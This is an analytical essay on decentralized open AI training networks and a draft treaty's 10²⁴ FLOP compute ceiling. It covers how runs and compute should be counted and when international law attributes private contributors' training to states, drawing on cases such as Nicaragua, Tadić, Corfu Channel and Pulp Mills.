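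Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to prevent this growth. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available methods for reducing communication. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression alone could allow a model eight times as large. Since larger models also need more training text, training it could take about 64 times as much compute, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nearly four times the draft's ceiling.

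The supply of processors is more doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that the world has AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s. Many of them may stand idle for long periods, but an open network could attract only a fraction of them. Epoch AI uses two older networks to guess the size of that fraction. At its peak, Folding@home performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and at that speed a 100-day training run would reach about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Bitcoin's mining equipment and buildings are worth about $30 billion, which could buy an AI data center large enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

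Both ceilings are loose analogies. Folding@home's processors would lose much of their speed on AI training, and Bitcoin's specialized chips cannot train models at all, so the higher figure only indicates how much money a decentralized network once attracted. Epoch AI concludes that the fast growth could last three to six years, but at the 20-fold annual growth it reports, a network would reach even the Bitcoin ceiling in just under three years. By then the largest companies would have moved further ahead, which supports the conclusion that open networks will not reach the frontier this decade.

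Epoch AI probably overestimated the speed of Covenant AI's network, which it estimated at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data center. Lidin and colleagues later published the network's round length, batch size and average number of selected updates. These imply a speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would make the network more than 4,000 times slower than the data center.

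Yet a network at that lower speed would still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 171 days. Covenant AI could have broken the draft's ban just by training for longer, without more contributors or better software. Reaching a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 21 times Covenant-72B's total compute, or roughly one year of growth at Epoch AI's rate. That growth may already have slowed. Had it continued at the same rate after March 2026, an open run would have passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the summer, but none is known to have done so by late November.

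A compute limit would also be stricter for an open network than for a company, because decentralized training wastes some of its operations. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight hurt a model's performance as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a data center to train an equally good model. A model the network trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one a company trained in a data center with about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

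### The dispute over thresholds

Critics of compute thresholds and researchers who see no urgent problem often have different thresholds in mind. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, was written when American proposals used a figure of 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of those proposals would have required data centers to check the identity of any customer using enough compute to train a model at that threshold. The essay points out that a developer could avoid the check by splitting a run across several facilities, perhaps as few as three or four, and staying below the threshold at each.

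It also objects to thresholds in general. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers. If lawmakers raise the threshold to exempt those developers, they also exempt models that better methods have made as capable as the largest earlier models.

Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider the fear of hidden training overstated. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough computing capacity to train a leading model, even if they spread it over many sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud firms already know which customers rent large amounts of computing capacity. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI added that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training. Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis finds internet connections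 less of an obstacle but reaches a similar conclusion about frontier training because of the shortage of processors.

These reassurances are convincing for a limit near the frontier, but not for one of 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 130 H100-equivalents could reach in ninety days. Far more than a dozen organizations own or can rent that many. A model trained with that much compute might also be unimpressive. *ImportAI 449* (2026), a newsletter issue, judged Covenant-72B to be roughly the kind of model a user would have welcomed in 2023 or 2024. But the draft sets its ceiling low on purpose. If its technical body cut the ceiling to a third after a year, or 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, to match the expected improvement in methods, repeating the Covenant-72B training run would be illegal.

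Hyperdimensional's objection about splitting is strongest against rules that measure one facility or one customer at a time. Ten data centers that each perform 10²³ FLOP on the same model perform 10²⁴ in total, and a rule that measures the whole run would count that total. Splitting the work would not let the developer use more compute, but it would make the run harder for an inspector to find. Epoch AI accepts this practical point and thinks decentralized projects limit which models regulation can reach, at least where enforcement depends on training in large data centers.

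### Run, state or cluster

Article IV of the draft prohibits "any training run" above the ceiling, so the limit seems to apply to each run. Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. In Covenant-72B, each contributor's 20 minutes of local training did that to its own copy of the model. A lawyer for the contributors could therefore argue that the project consisted of tens of thousands of tiny runs, all of them legal. Neither article contains a rule for adding them together.

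Adding together all contributors' computation better serves the limit's purpose, because what a model can do depends on the total computation used to train it, wherever the chips are. Defining all computation applied to a shared set of parameters as one run would settle the question.

A limit on each state's total compute would not keep any particular model below a given size. Under a quota of 10²⁴ FLOP per state, a country with ten unrelated projects of 2 × 10²³ FLOP each would exceed its limit without training any large model, while six countries could together train a model far above 10²⁴ FLOP and all stay within their quotas. Such quotas might still appeal to negotiators who want to divide computing capacity among nations.

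The draft uses a separate unit for hardware, the cluster. Chips with more combined speed or memory than 16 H100s form a covered cluster if they are in the same place, if very fast connections link them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition describes an open training network. Figures that Avraham and colleagues report imply that the pooled chips of Pluralis-8B were about as fast as 41 H100s, so the whole network would have been one covered cluster, including the gaming cards in contributors' homes. Scher and colleagues write that they set the threshold high enough to keep ordinary people from breaking the rules, but under their definition an ordinary person could still break them by joining a network.

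Even a well-drafted cluster rule could not replace a limit on training runs. A cluster rule is based on how fast a group of chips can calculate, so a group below its threshold can still exceed the limit on total training compute if it runs long enough.

### Work that does not enter the model

Covenant-72B's validator rejected about 31 percent of contributors' updates. The reported total of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP appears to cover only the accepted work. If the rejected contributors also trained for the full 20 minutes, the network performed about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. At the same rejection rate, a run with 8 × 10²³ FLOP of accepted work would have used a total of 1.16 × 10²⁴, so a limit between those two figures would allow the run only if rejected work did not count.

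The draft's definition of FLOP refers to operations "done", which suggests that rejected work counts. But there is good reason to exclude it, because a rejected update does not improve the shared model. If rejected work counted, an opponent could also push a project over the ceiling by flooding the validator with useless updates. Some rejected contributors may also have copied their submissions without doing any training.

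That reasoning fails for Teutonic-I. Contributors there submitted 2,163 challengers for testing, and 203 of them replaced the best model. The compute used on failed challengers was part of what it took to find the successful ones. If failed and successful challengers used the same compute on average, counting all of them would give a total almost eleven times as large as counting only the successful ones. A treaty could exclude updates that a validator discards for poor quality or bad faith, but include all complete trial models from which someone picks the best.

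Preliminary experiments pose a similar difficulty. Before Orion-100B, Cruz and his colleagues ran more than 700 experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using almost 15 trillion tokens in total. That comes to about 1.35 × 10²³ FLOP, some 200 times as much as Orion-100B used. The draft's definition of a training run includes large searches for good settings. The experiments would have required approval if they counted as one search, but the average experiment on its own used only about a fiftieth of the compute that would require approval.

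Reinforcement learning adds computation that the usual formula misses. In this form of training, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the scores determine how the parameters change. The startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes for such a run, INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, the network that generated the attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that adjusted the parameters. A count limited to the adjustments would miss 80 percent of the computation. The draft lists reinforcement learning as training, so its drafters probably meant to count both parts, but the text should make this explicit. This method is the main reason decentralized training could become harder to monitor, according to Transformer, because the chips need to exchange data less often.

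### When one run ends and another begins

Suppose an open network reaches 9 × 10²³ FLOP, stops for a month and then continues training the same model. If the pause started a new count, the ceiling would have no effect. The draft implies that the old count would continue. After a party halts an illegal run, Article IV allows "such a training run" to resume only with approval, which treats the resumed training as the same run. Negotiators could make this a general rule by attaching the count to the model's parameters, so that a pause, a change of software or a new group of contributors would not reset it.

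The same rule would apply to copies. If a different group added 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training to the published Covenant-72B, neither group would have performed more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but the resulting model would have taken 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the count stays with the parameters, the second group's count starts at the first group's total, and the added training breaks the limit. The second group can only comply if the first group recorded its total accurately and published it with the model.

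A strict rule of inheritance would make some harmless work illegal. DeepSeek-V3 already exceeds the draft's ceiling, so a hospital that fine-tuned it slightly on its own medical texts would immediately be in breach. The draft avoids this by setting a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Covenant AI used 14.8 billion tokens, or about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, to turn Covenant-72B into a chatbot. Counted separately, that training would not have required approval. Anyone who continued training the model after the treaty came into force could use about 230 billion tokens before reaching the post-training ceiling.

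However, the draft applies this ceiling to each post-training run and doesn't limit the number of runs. A network could train an existing model with 9 × 10²² FLOP, declare the run finished and begin another the next day. Twelve such runs would add 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The simplest remedy is a single running total for all post-training of a model and its copies, including work by different groups. Small adjustments would then remain legal until their total reached the limit.

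### Who keeps the tally

A contributor knows how much computation its own machine has done but usually not how much the others have done. The draft requires governments to report a run's expected FLOP in advance. For an open run, a dozen governments might submit overlapping reports, or none might if each expected another to do it.

Even the organizers have to guess in advance how much compute a run will use. Templar's *checkpoint one*, a progress report from the team behind Covenant-72B, announced a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens, but the run ended at about 1.1 trillion after participation fell. That overestimate was harmless, but an organizer whose project attracted twice as many contributors as expected could underestimate the total. In the Teutonic competition, nobody could have given a meaningful estimate, because each contributor decided privately how long to train.

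Coordinators differ in what they can observe during the run. Pluralis could count the text that passed through its system, since its own machines handled every passage in the first and last stages. Covenant AI's validator received only updates, so Covenant AI could multiply the number of selected updates by the prescribed number of tokens but could not tell whether a contributor had trained for longer or on more chips than the rules assumed. An outside government could make the same rough calculation if it had the blockchain records and the published settings, but it could not learn from either which countries the chips were in.

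Governments might instead estimate the total from hardware, by multiplying the chips' speed by their running time. This overestimates the compute used by open networks, because their chips spend much of their time waiting. Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its pooled chips could have performed. At that rate, the chips could have performed about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP during the run, more than four times the 2.6 × 10²² that the formula gives. A host state that used the hardware figure could wrongly accuse a network of exceeding the limit.

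The coordinator is best placed to count the compute used, and should have a duty to publish the running total and stop training before it reaches the limit. The total would need independent checks, because a coordinator who wants to finish the model has a reason to undercount. The draft relies on American and Chinese inspectors being physically present at "the training facility", but a run on several hundred private machines has no single site for them to inspect.

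### One run in six states

In a hypothetical example, an open network trains one model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP over ninety days, after the draft treaty has come into force. Private contributors in six states, A to F, supply the processors. All of these states except F are parties to the treaty. A private company incorporated in B coordinates the run.

The total includes only accepted updates, and the network trains a new model from scratch without pausing. The last column assumes the same chip efficiency that gave 130 H100-equivalents for a ninety-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

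| State | Share of the run (percent) | FLOP on its territory | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 62.4 |
| B (company's home state) | 25 | 3.0 × 10²³ | 39.0 |
| C | 15 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 23.4 |
| D | 10 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 15.6 |
| E | 6 | 7.2 × 10²² | 9.4 |
| F (outside the treaty) | 4 | 4.8 × 10²² | 6.2 |
| Total | 100 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 156.0 |

The run exceeds the ceiling by 20 percent, but the largest national share is less than half of the treaty's limit for a single run. Even if F's contribution were excluded because F never joined, the total would be 1.152 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each state counted only the operations on its own territory, all five parties could truthfully report that no one within their borders had performed 10²⁴ FLOP. D and E could add that the chips they hosted for the run were not a covered cluster, unless the treaty counted the whole network as a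 single cluster.

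## When a contributor's conduct counts as the state's own

None of the six states in this example trained the model itself, and as a general rule, private conduct is not the state's conduct. The International Law Commission notes in its commentary that a state could, in theory, be responsible for the conduct of everyone linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. International law avoids that approach to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organization, and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

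Four exceptions matter for training runs. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs (Article 4), bodies that exercise governmental authority (Article 5), and people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), and for conduct that it later adopts as its own (Article 11). If none of these applies, the conduct is not attributed to the state unless the states concerned have agreed on a special rule.

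The Commission completed these rules long before open training networks existed, but governments already apply them to conduct over computer networks. Brazil stated in 2021 that the general rules of attribution apply in cyberspace because it has no special ones, according to a collection of national positions by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia. The expert paper *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, applies Articles 4, 5 and 8 to hacking.

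### Public bodies and public powers

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, even if the motive is commercial. An organ can be a ministry, a court, an army unit or a town council. If a town's computing department connected spare servers to an open run to earn tokens, the state would have supplied those servers, even if the national government did not know about the run. A country's own law usually shows which bodies are organs, but the Commission adds that a state cannot escape responsibility by denying that status to a body that in fact acts as one.

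Under Article 7, official conduct still counts as the state's when officials exceed their authority or break their instructions. For example, if a defense laboratory has permission to train a model with up to 9 × 10²³ FLOP and its director lets the run continue past the treaty's ceiling, the excess training is also the state's conduct.

But if a technician secretly connects the laboratory's chips to an open network and keeps the tokens, a court would probably treat the work as private. Tribunals look at whether the person acted with apparent official authority. In the Caire case, which the Commission cites, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French national, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that came with it. The technician also uses the state's equipment, but registers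 anonymously and so doesn't appear to act with official authority.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the state's structure, including private companies, if the law gives them public powers. In the Commission's example, a railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. Training a language model looks more like selling tickets, although a company might qualify if the law gave it the task of building a model for national defense. The Commission accepts that which powers count as governmental depends partly on a society's history and traditions.

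A permit alone does not make a contributor's conduct the state's own, because the Commission excludes laws that merely allow an activity as part of the general regulation of the community. On this reasoning, the prior approval that the draft treaty requires for mid-sized runs would not make a private run the state's own. But if a government approved a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the approval itself would be an official act and would break the promise not to permit such runs.

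### How much control is enough

Article 8 is the exception most likely to matter for private contributors. It covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is sufficient, and the legal scholar Mačák argues that they are independent standards. A state that instructs a company to join a run could therefore be responsible even if it doesn't supervise the company's work afterwards. In every case, the instructions, direction or control must relate to the conduct that allegedly broke the law.

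The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, set a demanding test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. The United States had financed and supported the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted it held responsible for everything they did. If the contras had depended completely on the United States, the Court would have treated them as US state organs, even though they had no such legal status. Otherwise, Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred.

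Heavy subsidies and a high degree of dependence did not meet either test. The United States was responsible for its own support of the contras, but it was responsible for the contras' acts only in individual instances where it had taken part and given directions.

Thirteen years later, another court set a looser test. Duško Tadić was a Bosnian Serb on trial for war crimes, and some of the charges depended on whether the war in Bosnia was international. In *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* (1999), the appeal judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces had been fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. They held that "overall control" of an armed group was enough. To have such control, a state must do more than finance and equip the group. It must also help plan and supervise the group's operations. But it need not order each military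 action, according to the ICTY's case summary, *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*.

In the Bosnian Genocide case, the ICJ (2007) had to choose between the tests. Bosnia argued that Yugoslavia was responsible for the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men in July 1995. The Court kept effective control and rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility. It reasoned that the ICTY tried individuals and had not needed to settle when states are responsible. It also said that the involvement that makes a war international can differ from the involvement that makes a state responsible for a particular act. Its main objection was that overall control stretched the connection between the conduct of a state's organs and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point".

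Bosnia also argued that because genocide consists of many acts over time, the Court should assess control over the whole campaign. The Court rejected this argument and held that a claimant must show that the state gave instructions for, or had effective control over, each operation in which violations occurred. This test applies whatever the nature of the wrong, unless a treaty clearly provides otherwise.

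Lawyers still discuss the choice. Cassese (2007), one of the five judges who decided Tadić, re-examined it soon after the ruling in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. The looser test would change little for open training networks, however, because the Tadić judges limited it to organized armed groups. The IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a case-law page by the ICTY's successor body, reproduces the relevant passage. For a single person or a group without military organization, the judges looked for specific instructions about the particular act. Scattered owners of graphics cards have no military organization, so a claimant would need proof of instructions even under Tadić.

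### Payment in place of command

All three judgments concern armed groups whose commanders gave fighters orders. In the Covenant-72B training run, by contrast, anyone could join and be paid, and nobody could order a contributor to stay.

Such a network influences people mainly by paying them, and the ICJ has twice found financial support insufficient. Yugoslavia paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers, but the ICJ held that this did not automatically make them Yugoslav organs. The Court also accepted that the Bosnian Serb authorities would have had far fewer options without Yugoslav support, but it did not regard them as completely dependent. If a state paid tokens to every contributor in a training run, those payments alone would therefore not make the contributors its agents.

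The software is better evidence of control than the money. It specifies how long a contributor trains, on which text and with which settings, in more detail than most military orders contain. A private company set these requirements for Covenant-72B. If a ministry had set them and also operated the leading validator, a claimant could argue that the contributors were acting on the state's instructions.

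A contributor's conduct could also arguably count as the state's own if the state controls the training run. The Nicaragua test refers to control of *operations*, and a state might control a run through machines the run needs, even if it could not command any contributor. This argument would be strong for a state in the position of Pluralis, which admitted every machine and could end the run by shutting down its own machines. It would be weaker for a state in the position of Covenant AI, which could not refuse anyone entry and shared control with others.

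A court would also have to decide what counts as the operation. Only the run's total can exceed the limit, so the whole run is the natural unit. A state that controlled the run would meet the control requirement for all of it. If the state controlled only ten of the contributors, it would be responsible only for the work of those ten.

Attributing conduct to a state also requires proof. The Commission quotes the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which required claimants to "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". Blockchain registration numbers alone would not meet that standard. In Bosnian Genocide, the Court put the burden of proof on the claimant and, because the charges were exceptionally grave, required fully conclusive evidence, including for attribution. A court might accept weaker evidence for a breach of a compute limit, but it would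 still need to know who operated the machines. A government could exploit this by spreading its own chips over dozens of anonymous registrations, and other states might never be able to prove that the work was legally the state's.

### Contributors and supporters compared

The ratings below apply these rules to typical participants in a run that exceeds the limit, assuming that investigators have established who each participant is.

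| Participant | Attribution to the state | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a graphics card | Unlikely | The hobbyist acts on their own account; home and nationality do not matter |
| Paid operator | Unlikely | The network pays for the work; a state that hired the operator to join this run would change the answer |
| Public university | Arguable | Whether national law and practice make the university part of the state, and whether it joined officially |
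| State-owned cloud company | Unlikely | Whether the government used its ownership to make the company take part |
| Ministry that subsidizes nodes | Likely for the subsidy, unlikely for the recipients' training | Whether the grant requires recipients to join this run |
| Sovereign fund that holds the network's tokens | Unlikely; arguable if it becomes the leading validator | Whether it only owns the tokens or uses them to run part of the network |
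| Government that praises the run | Unlikely | Whether it accepts the run as its own |

Public universities are hard to classify because countries organize them differently. Where a university is part of the state administration, its computing center acts for the state when it joins a run, even if the purpose is purely scientific. An autonomous university may exercise some public powers, such as awarding state-recognized degrees, but Article 5 covers only the use of those powers, and training a model is not one of them. A student who runs a node from a dormitory at either kind of university is a hobbyist.

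A state-owned cloud company is legally separate from the state, and the Commission does not attribute its ordinary business to the state. In one case before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, a state-owned oil company had seized property, but nobody proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure, so the tribunal did not attribute it to Iran. In other cases, the state had used its control of a company to achieve a particular result, and the tribunal attributed the company's conduct to the state. Renting servers to anonymous customers is therefore the cloud company's own conduct, but if a minister told its board to reserve 500 chips for the run, that reservation would be attributed to the state.

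The ministry's grant is an official act, just as American support for the contras was. Knowingly subsidizing a run above the ceiling could therefore break the draft treaty's ban on activities that advance superintelligence, even though the recipients' training remained private conduct. A general subsidy for graphics cards would be harder to challenge, because the ministry would not have chosen how recipients used them. If the grant contract named the run and required recipients to keep their nodes connected to it, the recipients would be acting on the state's instructions and their training would probably count as the state's.

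The first question is whether a sovereign fund is itself a state organ, since some funds are accounts within a finance ministry and others are separate companies. Even a fund that is plainly an organ does not make contributors its agents by buying tokens. Its trades can change contributors' income, as Steeves's sales did on Bittensor, but this influence over a market falls well short of effective control.

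By contrast, a fund that staked enough tokens to become the leading validator would help decide in every round whose work entered the model. That selection would be the state's own conduct if the fund were a state organ or followed government instructions. The claim that the state controlled the run would then be serious, though the state could still reply that other people wrote the code and chose the data.

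### Praise and adoption

Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct after the event if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. The Commission distinguishes adoption from approval or endorsement, which governments often express without accepting responsibility. For example, a minister who calls a record-breaking training run a triumph for open science does not thereby make the state responsible for it.

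The leading example is the 1979 occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. The ICJ found that the militants who seized it were not at first acting for Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied. The Court held that this decision turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. In Bosnian Genocide, however, it treated a 2005 government declaration about killings near Srebrenica as political and not as an admission of responsibility.

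A government would come closer to the Tehran example if it took over an unfinished run. Suppose private contributors have performed 9 × 10²³ FLOP when a government declares the project a national program and uses its own data center to add another 3 × 10²³. The added work is the state's conduct under Article 4, and the earlier work is too if the state adopts it. The Commission sees good reason to apply a clear and unqualified adoption retroactively, which would make the whole 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP the state's conduct. The government could adopt only part of the project, because Article 11 applies only "to the extent" that the state accepts the conduct. Even then, it would exceed the ceiling if the treaty counted all the compute used to train the model's parameters.

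Merely downloading and using the published model is weaker evidence of adoption. The Commission requires adoption to be clear and unequivocal, and many governments might use an open model without endorsing how contributors trained it.

### The coordinating company in state B

The company in B that coordinates the six-state run is the easiest participant to find, and B's courts can give it orders. B is therefore an obvious target for complaints from other states, but this does not make the company's acts attributable to B. The Commission expressly rejects incorporation as a basis for attribution. Founding the company by a special law would not be enough either, because a company that a state establishes can still act independently.

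The answer would change if B had commissioned the model. A contract to train a model for B's army, to B's specifications, would be good evidence of instructions, but it would be less certain that those instructions covered the excess. If B ordered a model within the limit and the company extended training by 20 percent to improve the result, B could say that it had ordered a lawful run. The Commission accepts that a state giving lawful instructions generally does not bear the risk that they will be carried out unlawfully. It asks whether the excess was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A longer version of the same training looks incidental, which would favor attribution. B could not rely on this defense if it had effective control of the run, because conduct under effective control remains attributable even when people ignore particular instructions.

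B might also delegate part of the treaty's enforcement to the company, for example by giving it legal power to inspect contributors' machines. Under Article 5, the company's use of that power would count as B's conduct, even if the company used it badly. The company's training of the model would still count as private conduct.

### Volunteers who answer a government's call

Lawyers have already debated a case in which thousands of strangers worked together over the internet with some government involvement. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, publicly invited IT specialists from any country to join an "IT Army". About 300,000 people had reportedly responded by March (Väljataga, 2022, *Cyber vigilantism in support of Ukraine*). Many joined attacks meant to overload Russian websites with traffic. Like the contributors to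 an open training run, they needed no commander's approval and could stop at any time.

Assessments of Ukraine's responsibility for the IT Army differ. *IT Army of Ukraine* (2022), a report on the group's structure and targets, calls the evidence on instructions, direction and control "pretty clear-cut". The Ukrainian government has repeatedly denied controlling the group. In The Record's *How Ukraine's volunteer hackers have created a 'coordinated machine' around low-level attacks*, Pia Huesch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, pointed out that the government had called for the hackers, given them instructions and benefited from their work. She concluded only that this left questions about the government's involvement. Svantesson describes the ministry as coordinating the group "to some degree".

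The case for attribution is strongest for attacks that followed official instructions, because the Commission expressly lists people whom a state recruits as auxiliaries or sends abroad as "volunteers". That case does not extend to other hackers who, as Väljataga notes, organized themselves and had no association with state agencies. In CCDCOE's fictional *Scenario 05*, the evidence is enough to attribute hacking by soldiers to their state, but not the activities of a "Digital Army" and its supporters.

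If a minister published a link to a training program and asked citizens to help build a national model, there would be a good argument that contributors who ran the program as asked were acting on the state's instructions, even if they were unpaid strangers. The group would not need legal personality, because Article 8 also covers people who act together informally.

The comparison fails for the open runs that developers have described so far, because it depends on instructions from a state. A company that wanted processors issued the call to join Covenant-72B, and contributors joined for tokens. The hackers' instructions also concerned acts that might each be wrongful, whereas each contributor's training is lawful until the run's total passes the ceiling. A minister who asked people to contribute to a small run that later passed the ceiling would not obviously have instructed them to take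 part in an illegal one.

Humanitarian law, which applies to armed conflict, requires states to take responsibility for proxies in some circumstances, as Chatham House (2026) notes in a study of Russia's use of hackers as proxies. The draft compute treaty contains no equivalent rule for private contributors.

### Which runs attribution can reach

A training run is attributable to a state if a ministry or army conducts it, or if a private company conducts it on the state's instructions. An open run is probably also attributable to a state that operates its indispensable core, as the company Pluralis did in its own run. A run can also become attributable to a state if the government takes it over and declares it its own. In each case, a claimant can point to an official decision.

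When only some contributors act for a state, only their conduct counts as the state's own. If A's government had instructed every contributor on its territory to join the six-state run, A would have performed only 40 percent of the work. Whether that makes A responsible for the whole run depends on the treaty and on the rules for wrongs that several parties commit together.

None of the four exceptions covers a run with a private coordinator, a private validator and contributors who join for tokens, even if every machine is in a treaty state. Nor do they cover a run with no coordinator, apart from any nodes that a state operates or directs, because no government could control the whole run. A claim against a state over either kind of run has to rest on what the state itself failed to do. *IT Army of Ukraine* recounts that critics made such a claim against Russia after Estonian websites were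 attacked in 2007, accusing it of doing nothing meaningful to curb the attacks. In Bosnian Genocide, the ICJ likewise refused to attribute the massacre to Yugoslavia but found that Yugoslavia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide.

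## What a state must do about private contributors on its territory

A claimant who relies on a state's failure to prevent harm must show that the state had a duty to act and neglected it, but not that the private wrongdoers acted for the state. The failure is the conduct of the state's own officials, as it was when Yugoslavia failed to prevent the Srebrenica massacre. In the Tehran embassy case, Iran was likewise responsible for its authorities' failure to protect the building even before Khomeini endorsed the occupation.

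Private contributors in State D supply 10 percent of the example run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. State D would likewise be responsible for what its legislature, police and regulators failed to do. How much they must do depends mainly on the treaty's wording.

### Two wordings of the same promise

A strict treaty might provide that no run above the limit shall take place under a party's jurisdiction. This is an obligation of result, so D would be in breach if such a run took place, whatever it had done to prevent it. A milder treaty might require each party to take appropriate measures to prevent such a run. This is an obligation of conduct, so whether D was in breach would depend on its efforts.

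Under the strict wording, D's best defense would be to dispute where the run took place. A court could decide that a run takes place in every state that hosts part of it, which would put all five treaty states in breach. It could instead locate the run in B, the home of the coordinating company. Or it could require more than 10²⁴ FLOP on one state's territory, and then no state would be in breach. D would point out that its contributors performed only 12 percent of the permitted maximum. Negotiators could rule out this defense by adding the words "in whole or in part".

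Under the International Law Commission's Articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues. At a constant speed, the run passes the ceiling on day 75 of 90. If hosting part of the run is enough for a breach, D would be in breach from day 75, although its contributors did nothing that day that they had not done the day before. D might plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes compliance materially impossible. But the Commission does not accept difficulty as an excuse, and finding a few machines on one's own territory is usually difficult rather than impossible.

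The following comparison assumes that hosting part of a run is enough under the strict wording.

| What happened in D | "No run shall take place" | "Take appropriate measures" |
|---|---|---|
| D had suitable laws and checks but never learned of the contributors | Breach | No breach |
| D shut the contributors down, but a few resumed in secret | Breach | No breach |
| D received a specific warning and ignored it | Breach | Breach |
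| D passed no law and checked nothing | Breach | Probably a breach |

### Due diligence in three judgments

The standard behind the milder wording is what lawyers call due diligence. Courts apply it by asking what the state knew, what it could have done, how serious the risk was and whether its measures were reasonable.

The knowledge requirement goes back to *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters on October 22, 1946. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice refused to presume that a state knows about every unlawful act on its territory. But because outsiders can rarely investigate inside another country, the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt.

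Albania had kept a close watch on the channel. The nearest mine lay 500 meters from the shore, and laying the mines would have taken at least two hours. The Court's experts sailed a blacked-out motor ship past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and observers could see and hear it clearly. Albania had also neither investigated the mines nor protested about them. The Court concluded that Albania must have known of them. Albanian lookouts had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned the crews.

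Albania's own vigilance supplied much of the evidence against it. On that reasoning alone, D would be safer if it never looked for contributors.

A later case weakens that incentive. Uruguay had authorized a pulp mill on the river it shares with Argentina, and a treaty between them required each to prevent pollution. The International Court of Justice (2010) read this as a duty of due diligence over all activities under a party's jurisdiction and control. A party had to adopt appropriate rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor private operators. It also had to assess a risky project's effects before work began and keep monitoring them afterwards. A government that did no monitoring would therefore breach this duty even if it didn't know what the operators were doing.

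Argentina nevertheless lost the main part of its case. According to the Court's press release, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate with Argentina and their joint river commission, but not its substantive duties to protect the environment. Argentina, as the claimant, bore the burden of proof, although the Court expected Uruguay to help by producing the evidence it held. Cariboni (2010), in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*, thought the ruling mainly exposed the weakness of the pollution rules. The Court had measured the mill's discharges against limits set by the commission. A compute treaty could have the same weakness. If its technical body issued standards for data centers but none for home computers, D could comply with every standard and still host part of an illegal run.

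The procedural side of the judgment matters more to state B, the coordinating company's home state. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, notes that the Court linked due diligence to notifying other states of new projects. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, from the European Society of International Law, adds that the Court did not treat every procedural failure as a breach of the duty to prevent harm. By analogy, if B approved or discovered a training run, diligence would arguably require it to warn the states where contributors might be.

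The ruling on Srebrenica gives the most guidance on what a state must do once it sees a danger. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), the Court found that Belgrade had breached its duty to prevent genocide. Under the judgment, that duty arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it, which depend on its distance from the events, its links with the people involved and its legal powers. Belgrade had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces, and the European Union's negotiator had told President Milošević of his concern, but the authorities took no step to prevent the killings.

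A state cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. This would defeat D's most obvious excuse, the fact that the run would still have reached 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP if D's contributors had never joined and nobody had replaced them. However, the Court said it was not setting a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent, so D could argue that a compute limit calls for a different approach.

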